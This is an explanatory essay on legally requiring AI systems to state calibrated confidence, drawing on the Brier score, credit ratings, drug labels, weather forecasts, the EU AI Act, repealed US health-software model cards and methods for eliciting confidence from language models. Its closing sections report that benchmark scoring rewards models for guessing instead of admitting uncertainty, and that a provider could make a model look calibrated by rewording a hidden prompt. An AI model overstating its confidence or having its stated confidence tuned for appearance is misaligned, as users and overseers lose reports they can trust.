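# Requiring AI systems to state calibrated confidence: lessons from credit ratings, drug labels and weather warnings

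## What a calibrated risk statement is, and three regimes that produce them

A risk statement gives the chance of an event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 2% chance that a company defaults on its debt within a year. Such statements are calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The equivalent for an AI system is a confidence statement, in numbers or words, of how likely its output is to be right.

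A legislator who wanted AI systems to make such statements honestly could draw on precedents. Credit rating agencies, drug manufacturers and weather services have published statements of risk for decades under laws or official directives, and researchers have compared many of those statements with what happened next.

### Why calibration is not enough

Calibration is a property of a set of statements, not of a single one. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain is not necessarily wrong if the day stays dry, because about one in ten such days should be dry. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of specialists under the World Meteorological Organization, therefore tells forecasters in its online guide to verify probabilities in sets. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), a study of almost 13 million rain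 forecasts, gives the formal condition that, for every probability *f* the forecaster uses, the event must follow with relative frequency *f*. "Event" here means what the probability refers to, together with the rule for deciding whether it happened.

Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. Forecaster A gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Forecaster B gives a 15% chance on 80 of the days, 12 of which turn out wet, and a 90% chance on the other 20, 18 of which turn out wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, because each probability they give matches how often it rains on the days they give it. But A could have taken the 30% from a table of past rainfall, and A's forecasts don't help a builder choose which day to pour concrete.

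Unlike A's forecasts, B's have resolution, which is how much the outcome frequencies differ between one stated probability and another. B's forecasts separate days that are wet 15% of the time from days that are wet 90% of the time, while a forecaster who always states the average has no resolution.

A score that registers both properties has been in use since the middle of the last century. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a three-page article from the US Weather Bureau, proposed averaging the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

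Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ the probability stated on occasion i, and oᵢ the outcome. Lower is better and zero is perfect. For A, each of the 30 wet days adds 0.7² = 0.49 and each of the 70 dry days adds 0.3² = 0.09. The total is 21, or 0.21 per day. For B, the 80 days at 15% add 10.2 and the 20 days at 90% add 1.8, which makes 12 in all, or 0.12 per day. (Brier himself summed the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scale runs to 2 and his figures are double the modern ones. His own example also had rain on three occasions in ten, and a constant 30% scored 0.42 there.)

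The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Group k holds nₖ forecasts at probability fₖ, and the event followed in a share oₖ of them; ō is the share over all the forecasts together. Then:

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

- uncertainty = ō × (1 − ō)
- reliability = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (fₖ − oₖ)²
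- resolution = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (oₖ − ō)²

Uncertainty depends only on the weather, and here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so a more reliable forecaster has a lower value. It is zero for both A and B. Resolution is zero for A. For B it is 0.8 × (0.15 − 0.30)² + 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.30)² = 0.018 + 0.072 = 0.09, which accounts for all of B's lead.

A third forecaster, C, illustrates the reliability term. C sorts the days exactly as B does but gives probabilities that are too extreme, 5% on the 80 drier days and 100% on the 20 wetter ones.

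| Forecaster | Statement | Uncertainty | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% every day | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 15% on 80 days, 90% on 20 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| C | 5% on the same 80 days, 100% on the same 20 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

A statute that required only calibration would pass A and fail C, although C has the far better score. Calibration still matters, because C's exaggeration harms some users. Suppose one builder can cover a site for $100 a day and loses $200 if rain falls on it uncovered, so covering saves money when the chance of rain is above 50%. With A's forecasts, this builder never covers and loses $6,000 over the 100 days. With B's or C's, the total cost is $4,400. A second builder faces the same possible loss but can cover for $20, so covering saves money when the chance is above 10%. With A's or B's forecasts, this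 builder covers every day, at a total cost of $2,000. With C's, the builder leaves the site open on the 80 days when C forecasts a 5% chance. Rain falls on 12 of them, and the total cost is $2,800, which is $800 more than with A's forecasts.

### What the numbers look like in practice

Real forecasters resemble C more than B. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts by his colleagues and found that rain fell more often as the stated probability rose, but only half the time when they had said 80% or more. He advised forecasters to adjust the scale. This kind of miscalibration is easy to fix, since anyone with the record can relabel "90%" as "50%". Relabeling can't supply missing resolution, because that takes knowledge of the individual case.

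Bickel and colleagues' data from 734 US stations between November 2008 and October 2010 show the same imbalance on a much larger scale. For the colder half of the year, the National Weather Service's one-day-ahead forecasts averaged 20.1%, and rain or snow fell 21.8% of the time. Their Brier score was 0.090. Forecasting 21.8% every day would have scored 0.170, so the forecasts removed 47% of the uncertainty, which meteorologists call the skill score. (Forecaster B's is 43%.) Resolution added about ten times as much to that score as miscalibration took away. Yet most of the Service's stated probabilities in the warmer half of the year failed a strict statistical test of calibration. The test could detect small departures because there were roughly 250,000 forecasts at each lead time, and it treated forecasts as independent even though neighbouring stations often share the same storm. A legal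 standard of no detectable miscalibration would therefore have failed a forecaster with considerable skill.

A looser standard, which only requires forecasts to be right on average, can accept bad forecasts. The forecasts that the private company CustomWeather issued 14 days ahead averaged 30.5% in the cold season, almost matching the observed frequency of 30.7%. But their Brier score was 0.270, worse than the 0.213 that repeating the average would have scored. The agreement has to hold at each stated probability, because errors can cancel out in a single overall comparison.

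A law also cannot simply set a maximum Brier score, because good scores are easier to get when the event is rarer. If an event happens in one of every hundred cases, a forecaster who always says "1%" scores 0.0099 without knowing anything about the individual cases. A score is meaningful only when compared with what a forecaster who knew just the base rate would have scored on the same cases.

The Brier score rewards forecasters for stating what they believe, which matters a great deal for regulation. Brier worried about forecasters "playing the system" by stating whatever would score well instead. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is p and states f. The expected score, where lower is better, is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which rearranges to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when f equals p, so a forecaster who cares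 only about the score does best by stating p.

### Credit ratings, drug labels and weather forecasts

A credit rating is a letter grade, from AAA downwards, for how likely a borrower or a security is to pay what it owes. Private agencies issue the grades for investors, banks and insurers, and the borrower usually pays for them. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) counted ten registered agencies at the end of 2024. A year earlier, registered agencies had about 2.1 million ratings outstanding, 94% of them from Fitch, Moody's and S&P. Registration is voluntary under the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006, but it had practical value because federal and state laws attached benefits and requirements to registered agencies' ratings, as the SEC's *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2007) acknowledged.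 In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules. State insurance regulators kept theirs, and their association, the NAIC, converts ratings into its own designations for setting insurers' reserves. SEC staff examine each agency every year for conflicts of interest, internal controls and whether it follows its own methods, but the law forbids the Commission to regulate the substance of the ratings or the methods. In the European Union, agencies must register under a 2009 regulation, and the European Securities and Markets Authority supervises them. The regulation requires agencies to validate their methods against experience, including by backtests (checks of past risk statements against what then happened), and also bars public authorities from interfering with the content of ratings.

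The manufacturer of a prescription drug writes the statement of its risks, and a regulator has to approve it. US rules, in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, prescribe the content and order of the label that doctors and pharmacists consult. The label lists the adverse reactions seen in clinical trials, generally with their rates. For the most serious risks it may open with a boxed warning, the most prominent kind that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require. The manufacturer pays for the trials that supply the rates, and its fees fund part of the FDA's review. FDA reviewers check the proposed label against the trial data before the drug goes on sale. Afterwards the manufacturer must report adverse events it learns of, and since 2007 the FDA has had the power to order safety changes to the label. EU law, chiefly Directive 2001/83/EC, requires a summary of product characteristics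 for health professionals and a package leaflet for patients. The European Medicines Agency assesses both texts for medicines with an EU-wide authorisation, and national authorities assess them for the rest. The European texts commonly sort side effects into frequency bands, from "very common", meaning at least one patient in ten, down to "very rare", meaning fewer than one in 10,000.

Public weather forecasts in the United States come from the National Weather Service, part of the Department of Commerce. Taxpayers fund it, and anyone may use what it issues. A statute dating to 1890 makes the government responsible for forecasting the weather and issuing storm warnings, but it does not mention probabilities. The agency's own directives govern how forecasts are checked. One of them, the National Weather Service's *Verification* (2011), tells staff how to match forecasts and warnings with observations,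 and it defines reliability and resolution in the working group's terms. Most warnings state no probability. For these, the Service computes measures such as the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that are not followed by the event warned of. Under the directive, managers may treat a score well above average as one reason for an award, but scores do not set the criteria for rating an individual forecaster. The directive's reasons are that scores seldom capture the full quality of a set of forecasts and that no two forecasters face the same weather. Outsiders can also check the forecasts themselves, as Bickel and colleagues did with those on the Service's public website.

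### How close each regime comes to mandated calibration

None of these regimes is a pure case of a law that requires calibrated probabilities. Rating agencies describe their ratings as opinions, and a letter grade ranks borrowers without committing the agency to a default probability, the chance that a borrower or security fails to pay within a stated period. The U.S. Code's *Universal ratings symbols* section comes close to requiring one. It directs the SEC to make every registered agency keep written policies for assessing the probability of default, but the rules don't require agencies to publish that probability.

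Agencies do have to publish their record. Egan-Jones' *2025 Form NRSRO Annual Certification* (2025), from one of the smaller registered agencies, gives for each grade the share of ratings that moved to another grade or ended in default over one, three and ten years. One of its tables starts from a single AAA rating and two AA+ ratings, which is far too few to establish how often such borrowers default. Even with larger samples, a reader could use such a table only to check resolution, which is whether low grades default more often than high ones. The reader could not check calibration, because the agency stated no probability to compare with the default rate. SEC staff write in their report that registration is no "seal of approval" and that users must assess the quality of ratings for themselves.

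Most numbers on drug labels describe the past. If 12% of the people who took a drug in its trials had headaches, the label can report that figure, which remains true whatever happens to later patients. The figure becomes a forecast only when a doctor applies it to a patient, who may be older or sicker than the trial volunteers. FDA guidance offers manufacturers standard wording to warn that trial rates may not reflect rates in practice. When used as a forecast for individuals, a label that gives one rate for everybody has no more resolution than forecaster A. Some labels improve on this by giving separate figures by dose, age or kidney function.

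Of the three regimes, rain forecasting comes closest to producing calibrated risk statements. The forecaster gives a probability for a defined event (measurable precipitation within a set period), and the outcome is known within a day or so. This happens thousands of times. But no statute requires the forecasts to be calibrated. A public body checks its own forecasts under its own directive, and it has no customers to lose by saying 50% when it does not know.

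An AI provider, the firm that builds an AI system, is in a different position from any of these institutions. A rating agency judges someone else's debt, even when the issuer pays for the rating. A drug manufacturer must describe the dangers of its own product, but in one document that a regulator reads before the first sale. A law on AI confidence statements would require a private seller to state, with each answer, the chance that its own product is wrong, in cases no official has reviewed. Brier's score favours an honest probability only when the forecaster has no other interest at stake, and a seller has several. A low figure may send customers to a competitor, while a blanket warning on every answer may look like an easy way to guard against lawsuits. What would a law have to contain to make it worthwhile for such a seller to state an honest and informative probability?

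## Start from what AI law already requires

A European Union law will require some AI providers to declare how accurate their systems are. The United States had a comparable rule for hospital software from January 2025, but the responsible agency has repealed it. Neither rule required a system to state how likely a particular output was to be right, so a drafter who wants that would be adding a new requirement.

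### What the EU AI Act makes providers declare

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. The term covers AI used as a safety component of regulated products such as lifts, and AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. A general-purpose chatbot is usually not high-risk, so Articles 13 to 15 do not apply to most of what people ask it.

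Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it throughout its life. The provider must declare that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum level and names no metric, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

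Article 13 also requires the instructions to give the accuracy that the provider tested for and that users can expect, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must give the system's performance for specific groups of people and, where applicable, information that helps in interpreting the output. The instructions go to the deployer, meaning the bank, employer or hospital that uses the system. A rejected applicant has a separate right under Article 86 to ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but not how likely the output was to be wrong.

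Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. The article leaves the method open. A provider could offer a paragraph in a manual or a standing notice on the screen instead of a confidence figure beside each output, even though only the confidence figure would help an overseer decide which outputs to doubt.

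### Why an accuracy figure is not a confidence statement

A warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how much the two can differ. Epic, a large American maker of patient-record software, supplied hospitals with a program that scores each patient's risk. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) checked it against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The results below are for alerts set to go off at a score of 6.

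| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The program was right in 30,618 stays, an accuracy of 80%. Because sepsis is rare, a program that never raised an alert would have been right 93% of the time. A nurse looking at an alert needs to know how likely that alert is to be right. Only 843 of the 6,971 alerts, or 12%, concerned a patient who had sepsis.

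A provider could choose metrics that are less inflated when the event is rare. The program caught 33% of sepsis cases and gave no alert in 83% of stays without sepsis. A deployer who knew both rates could work out how often alerts would be right, but the answer depends on how common sepsis is among the deployer's own patients. If those rates held in a hospital where 2% of patients developed sepsis, only about 4% of alerts would be right, though the declared figures would be unchanged.

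Even the 12% is an average over all alerts, some for patients who barely crossed the threshold and some for patients far above it. A confidence statement for one output would have to give these patients different probabilities, a property called resolution in weather forecasting. The alert alone has very little resolution. The chance of sepsis is 7% across all patients, 12% for those with an alert and 5% for those without one. The alert removes about 1% of the uncertainty, by the same calculation that gave the National Weather Service's rain forecasts a skill score of 47%.

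A carelessly drafted clause could let providers report a system's overall accuracy in place of its confidence in each output. If a statute told providers to "state the accuracy of the system with each output", a provider whose system scored 80% in testing could print 80% next to everything. That figure would be calibrated on cases like those in the test, but as useless as forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day.

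### Later dates and unfinished standards

The duties in Articles 13 to 15 do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

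The amending regulation did not change the wording of the three articles, but it allows exceptions. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt secondary rules that specify where the duties in Articles 9 to 15, among others, may be limited for AI in certain products. The duties may be limited only if the product's safety law already gives equivalent protection and overall protection does not fall. The accuracy duties for some products could therefore end up in sector-specific law, and a drafter who amended only Article 15 might miss them.

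Much of the practical content will come from technical standards. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on topics including accuracy, transparency and human oversight. They missed the original deadline of April 2025, and in October 2025 they adopted exceptional procedures meant to deliver the main texts by the end of 2026. The Commission gave the delay as a reason for moving the dates. The European Union has since instructed the Commission to request further standards, so that manufacturers can satisfy the AI Act and their product law together.

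Until a cited standard defines the "relevant accuracy metrics", the provider largely decides what they are. A standard on accuracy could include calibration as a metric without any change to the Act. Requiring a confidence figure for every output through a standard would be harder, because a standard can spell out the duties already in the articles but can't add a new one.

### The 31 source attributes in American health software

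The American rule was more specific, and it was in force long enough to be judged. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies the software that hospitals and doctors use to keep patient records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. In a letter to ONC, the California Department of Justice (2026) cites a federal finding that about three in four doctors in office practice use certified software, as do almost all acute-care hospitals that the federal government doesn't run.

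In its HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, ONC added a condition for certified software that offered predictive tools, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission risk score. From January 2025, developers had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered: who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, known risks, training data, validation, performance and plans for upkeep. ONC called the result a model card, and many people compared it to the nutrition label on food.

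Several entries covered performance. Developers had to report how valid the tool's predictions were, both on data from the same source as the training data and on outside data. But ONC did not prescribe a measure of validity, and it let developers mark some entries as unavailable, including the results on outside data. The information also did not have to appear next to the prediction. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology trade society, says developers could use "direct display, drill down, or link out". A card could therefore comply while being several clicks away from the alert it described, and its entries were the same for every patient.

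ONC proposed to scrap the cards in December 2025, after less than a year of use. The law firm Reed Smith summed up the grounds as a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy on AI. The California letter sets out four arguments from the proposal:

- Most clinicians lacked the time or the technical background for the cards, and there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened an entry.
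- The savings and benefits that ONC had expected from transparency had not appeared. As Healthcare Dive (2025) reported, ONC knew of no public evidence that the cards had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or to test one on local data.
- Technology companies that sold similar tools outside the certification programme had no such duty, which certified developers called "unacceptable".
- A lighter burden would encourage innovation.

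ONC published its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. It scaled back much of the proposal, removing 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of the planned 34. But it still removed the cards and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, with effect from 28 December 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's stated reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

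The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, which is the present value of $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7% (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). This figure covers everything the rule removed, so it does not show what the cards cost. The American Medical Informatics Association pointed out in its *Public Comments on the Proposed Rule* (2026) that developers had already paid to build the cards, so only the cost of upkeep could still be saved.

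According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the comments on the cards opposed removing them. Support for removal came mainly from the developers' complaints that ONC repeated in its proposal. The developers' trade body, the EHR Association (2026), welcomed the final rule in general terms but didn't mention the cards.

### Does non-use show that disclosure is worthless?

ONC's case has two steps. Clinicians did not open the cards, and therefore the cards did little good.

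The first step is plausible, since people on a busy ward have little time to follow a link and read about training data, but it is poorly documented. ONC pointed to an absence of public evidence, which is weaker than a count of how often people opened the cards, and it had never required developers to keep one. AMIA asked what literature review or monitoring supported the claim, and noted that the requirement had been in force only during 2025. But AMIA also conceded that physicians "may not always access the information", though it said they would trust a tool less if nobody provided it.

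The second step is weaker, because clinicians were not the main intended readers. AMIA said the cards were for the committees that decide which tools a health system buys and how staff should use them. Such a committee might open a card once, before a purchase that affects every later patient. A count of views during care would be close to zero even if the card had led the committee to reject a bad product.

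There is also no proof that committees used the cards in this way. The California Department of Justice began asking hospitals about their algorithms in 2022, before the cards existed, and many replied that they relied on the vendor's assurances and had little insight into its models. Those replies establish a need for more information. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an alliance of health systems and technology firms, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. AMIA cites an American Medical Association poll in which 72% of physicians said that performance metrics and validation data would be useful. But people who say they want a label may still not read it. Perhaps the best evidence of demand is that the Coalition tested its own model cards in 36 health systems. ONC could fairly reply that hospitals that want cards can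 evidently get them without a federal rule.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but not every hospital can. AMIA feared that developers would start charging extra for formerly certified features and that small providers could not afford them.

The evidence suggests only that clinicians made little use of a long, static document stored away from the prediction. A clinician deciding whether to act on an alert needs to know how likely this patient is to have sepsis, and no card included that probability. The repeal therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if a tool displayed a probability with each alert. People may ignore that number too, but finding out would require a direct test.

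An episode from the same week in October suggests another kind of disclosure, one that doesn't depend on clinicians reading it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had sued for records of a Medicare pilot in which AI tools help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. The reviewers thus reversed 58% of the AI's refusals or deferrals (22 of every 38). That figure comes from a record of the AI's outputs and what happened to them on review.

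ONC could abolish the cards within two years partly because nobody had gathered the evidence needed to defend them. A law on confidence statements should therefore name the people meant to use the statements and require deployers to log, from the first day, how often users see them and whether they then act differently. If the statements turn out to do no good, the log would at least provide evidence for repeal.

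### The FDA and medical software

ONC's argument that the FDA should oversee the safety of algorithms applies only to software the FDA reviews. Nonalgorithmic notes that many of the decision-support tools built into patient records fall outside device review. AMIA adds that FDA guidance issued in 2026 put more of them outside the agency's oversight.

Where the FDA does regulate, it treats performance much as the AI Act does, as a property of the whole product. Binding rules for several types of image-reading software require the label to include a detailed summary of the performance tests, with results for different sorts of case. In draft guidance of January 2025, the agency recommended that the labels of AI-enabled devices in general explain the output and describe performance, and it suggested a model card as one possible format. Guidance of this kind does not bind manufacturers. The agency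 has yet to settle its approach to generative AI. It published a discussion paper in August 2026, according to Reuter (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*, and by November it had received hundreds of comments, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

The FDA's older guidance, from 2022, said that software giving a risk probability for a specific disease counts as a medical device, while software that only presents options for a doctor to weigh could avoid review. A developer could therefore reduce its regulatory burden by leaving the probability out. Before requiring confidence statements, legislators should check whether related rules give developers a reason to omit them.

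### Proposals to require uncertainty estimates

Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024) argue in *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* that uncertainty estimates should be a required part of any model deployed in the real world, and that they could meet several of the Act's demands for transparency and accuracy. The dilemma is that, here too, a neighbouring rule gets in the way. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its provider, if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Some methods of estimating uncertainty need more computation, which could push a model over this threshold. This is a real problem for methods that train several copies of a model and compare their answers, since five copies take about five times the computation. It hardly arises for methods that question a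 finished model, because the threshold applies only to training computation.

In *The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2023) propose that decision-makers should have to consider how uncertain a rule's output is for a particular person before applying it, because a rule that works well on average can fail for someone unusual. They would require more certainty when a wrong decision would do more harm. This is closer to a confidence statement for each output than anything in Articles 13 to 15, although the duty would fall on the decision-maker and would not oblige anyone to publish a number.

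No jurisdiction appears to have adopted a general requirement that AI systems state calibrated confidence. The EU AI Act permits a confidence figure for each output and may in some cases encourage one, but providers can comply without it. US federal law has no equivalent for AI systems, and its closest rule is in consumer credit. A lender that turns someone down because of a credit score must tell that person the score, the range of possible scores and the main factors that counted against them. The score concerns one person and one decision, but the lender need not say what chance of default it represents.

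## Check that AI systems can state a calibrated confidence

A legislator should not require what no provider can deliver. The best language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, can already give fairly well-calibrated confidence figures for short, checkable answers. Their figures are much less reliable for long answers and tasks with many steps.

Older prediction software, such as a sepsis alert or a credit score, already computes a number, so its maker only has to compare that number with actual outcomes and correct it. A language model produces text, so someone must choose how to get a confidence figure from it. The main methods require different things from the provider and fail in different ways.

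### Probabilities inside the model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. For a multiple-choice question, these probabilities give a confidence figure directly. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) takes the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the point where the answer letter is due and rescales them to add up to 1. If B has a probability of 0.60 and the other three letters total 0.20, the confidence in B is 0.60/0.80, or 75%.

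An open answer usually takes several tokens. Multiplying their probabilities would penalise long answers, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.71. Both figures measure how likely the model was to write those exact words, not how likely the answer is to be true. A correct answer that can be phrased in ten ways may therefore get a low figure for each phrasing.

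The figure also depends heavily on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models, which anyone can download and inspect, on four sets of questions, giving 20 combinations. They held each answer fixed and read its token probability twice, once after the bare question and once after the full prompt that had produced the answer. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt. The probabilities were too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the full prompt.

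Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning usually settles the answer, so the answer's tokens get high probabilities whether it is right or wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Beyond Binary Rewards* using expected calibration error. To compute it, a tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The error for answer-token probabilities was 0.36, which means that confidence differed from the share of right answers by 36 percentage points on average.

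These problems matter to anyone who uses a threshold to decide which outputs a human should check. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions from the British parliament by topic, using eight reasonable set-ups. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule that sent every output with a token figure below 0.99 to a reviewer would have flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the set-up. The lowest share came from a set-up in which the model reasoned first. Yorke warns that the procedure may have read the wrong token there, a mistake deployers could easily make too.

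Token probabilities take almost no effort to record, but only a cooperative provider can supply them. Companies that sell access to closed models often withhold them, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues note in *ConfidenceBench* (2026). A law that relied on this method would need to require providers to disclose them.

### Asking the model, once or several times

The simplest method is to ask the system for its confidence. Kim and Kang asked for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". This works with any model and requires only ordinary access.

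A model's stated confidence is informative for short factual questions, even though it is only more generated text. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash 99 trivia questions. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 94% of the time for Sonnet and 96% for DeepSeek. (This statistic is called AUROC, and chance would give 50%.) The calibration errors were 0.05 and 0.03, respectively. These are all rough estimates because the models gave only eight and nine wrong answers, respectively.

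Small changes in how a model is asked for its confidence can change the confidence it states. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the question without changing its meaning, the stated confidence crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of the same answers. When asked separately, after answering, how likely its answer was to be true, DeepSeek gave an average confidence of 78%, although 91% of its answers were right. A provider could therefore make the same model look well calibrated or far too cautious by changing one sentence of a prompt that users never see.

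Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. This takes several times as much computing, and it measures only consistency, while a model can be consistently wrong. In Meyer and colleagues' test, three further attempts all repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones much less well than the stated number did. Its AUROC was 77% for DeepSeek and 79% for Sonnet. Yorke found the same problem on a larger scale. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups chose the same topic, but the human coders had chosen another. The humans may have been wrong about some of these, since a parliamentary question can fit two topics.

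Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, compared models from six companies on the same 41 tasks and found that they tended to fail on the same ones. The strength of the correlation between their errors depended on how strictly he marked the answers.

### Predictors trained on past answers

A provider can also train a second model to estimate whether the first one is right. The training data are questions, the first model's answers, and a mark for each answer. Damani and colleagues built such predictors for a small open model with seven billion parameters. The best predictor had a calibration error of 0.07 on the kind of question it was trained on, and 0.24 on six sets of unfamiliar questions. A version that needs less computation, a simple formula applied to the model's internal state, went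 from 0.10 to 0.38.

The full predictor needs thousands of marked answers and a second model running alongside the first. The less resource-intensive one needs access to the model's internals, which most deployers of closed models don't have.

Anyone with a record of an AI system's answers, marked right or wrong, can correct its stated confidence by replacing each figure with how often answers given with that confidence were right. Brier advised the same step for rain forecasts. The correction holds only for questions like those in the record.

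### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

In conformal prediction, the user fixes the probability of being right, and the method works out how vague the answer has to be. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a patient who has one of four diseases. An ordinary system might report disease B with a probability of 75%, while a conformal system reports "B or D" at a confidence level of 95%.

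Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses, none of whom the developer used to train the model. The hospital can then proceed as follows:

1. For each of the 99, note the probability that the model gave to the disease the patient really had.
2. Sort these figures and take the fifth lowest, say 0.08.
3. For a new patient, list every disease to which the model gives at least 0.08.

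The list omits the true disease only if the new patient's figure for it would rank among the five lowest of all 100. If the new patient comes from the same population as the others, every rank is equally likely, so this happens 5% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are not calibrated. A bad model produces longer lists, and a list of all four diseases is always right but doesn't help the doctor narrow the diagnosis. Short lists therefore indicate a good system, much as high resolution indicates a good forecaster.

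The guarantee depends on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the 100 patients were equally likely to have arrived in any order. A new strain of a disease, a younger group of patients, or moving the software to another hospital breaks this assumption. The guarantee is also an average over all patients. If one patient in six is a child, a system could cover 98% of adults and only 80% of children and still reach 95% overall. To protect particular groups, a drafter would have to ask for the hit rate in each.

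A deployer can do all this without the provider's help if the software scores each possible answer and the deployer has enough confirmed cases of its own. The method suits diagnoses, credit decisions and numerical estimates, where the possible answers form a list or a range. Free-text answers have no such list, so someone must first decide which alternatives count.

### Why training makes models overconfident

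In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that modern image-recognition networks overstated their confidence more than smaller, earlier ones did, and that rescaling the outputs with a single number removed much of the error. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large language models could partly predict which of their own answers were right. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before the later stage of training that used human feedback, but matched it less closely afterwards.

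*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprinted OpenAI's plots and offered an explanation. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The developer scores it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. As with the Brier score, honest probabilities earn the best score on average. If a model's probabilities were systematically too high, scaling them down would improve its score, so training tends to correct them.

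Later stages reward right answers, and so do the tests developers use to compare models. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were scored this way. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. It scores 68 on average if it guesses and 60 if it says "I don't know", so its developer has reason to prefer a model that guesses.

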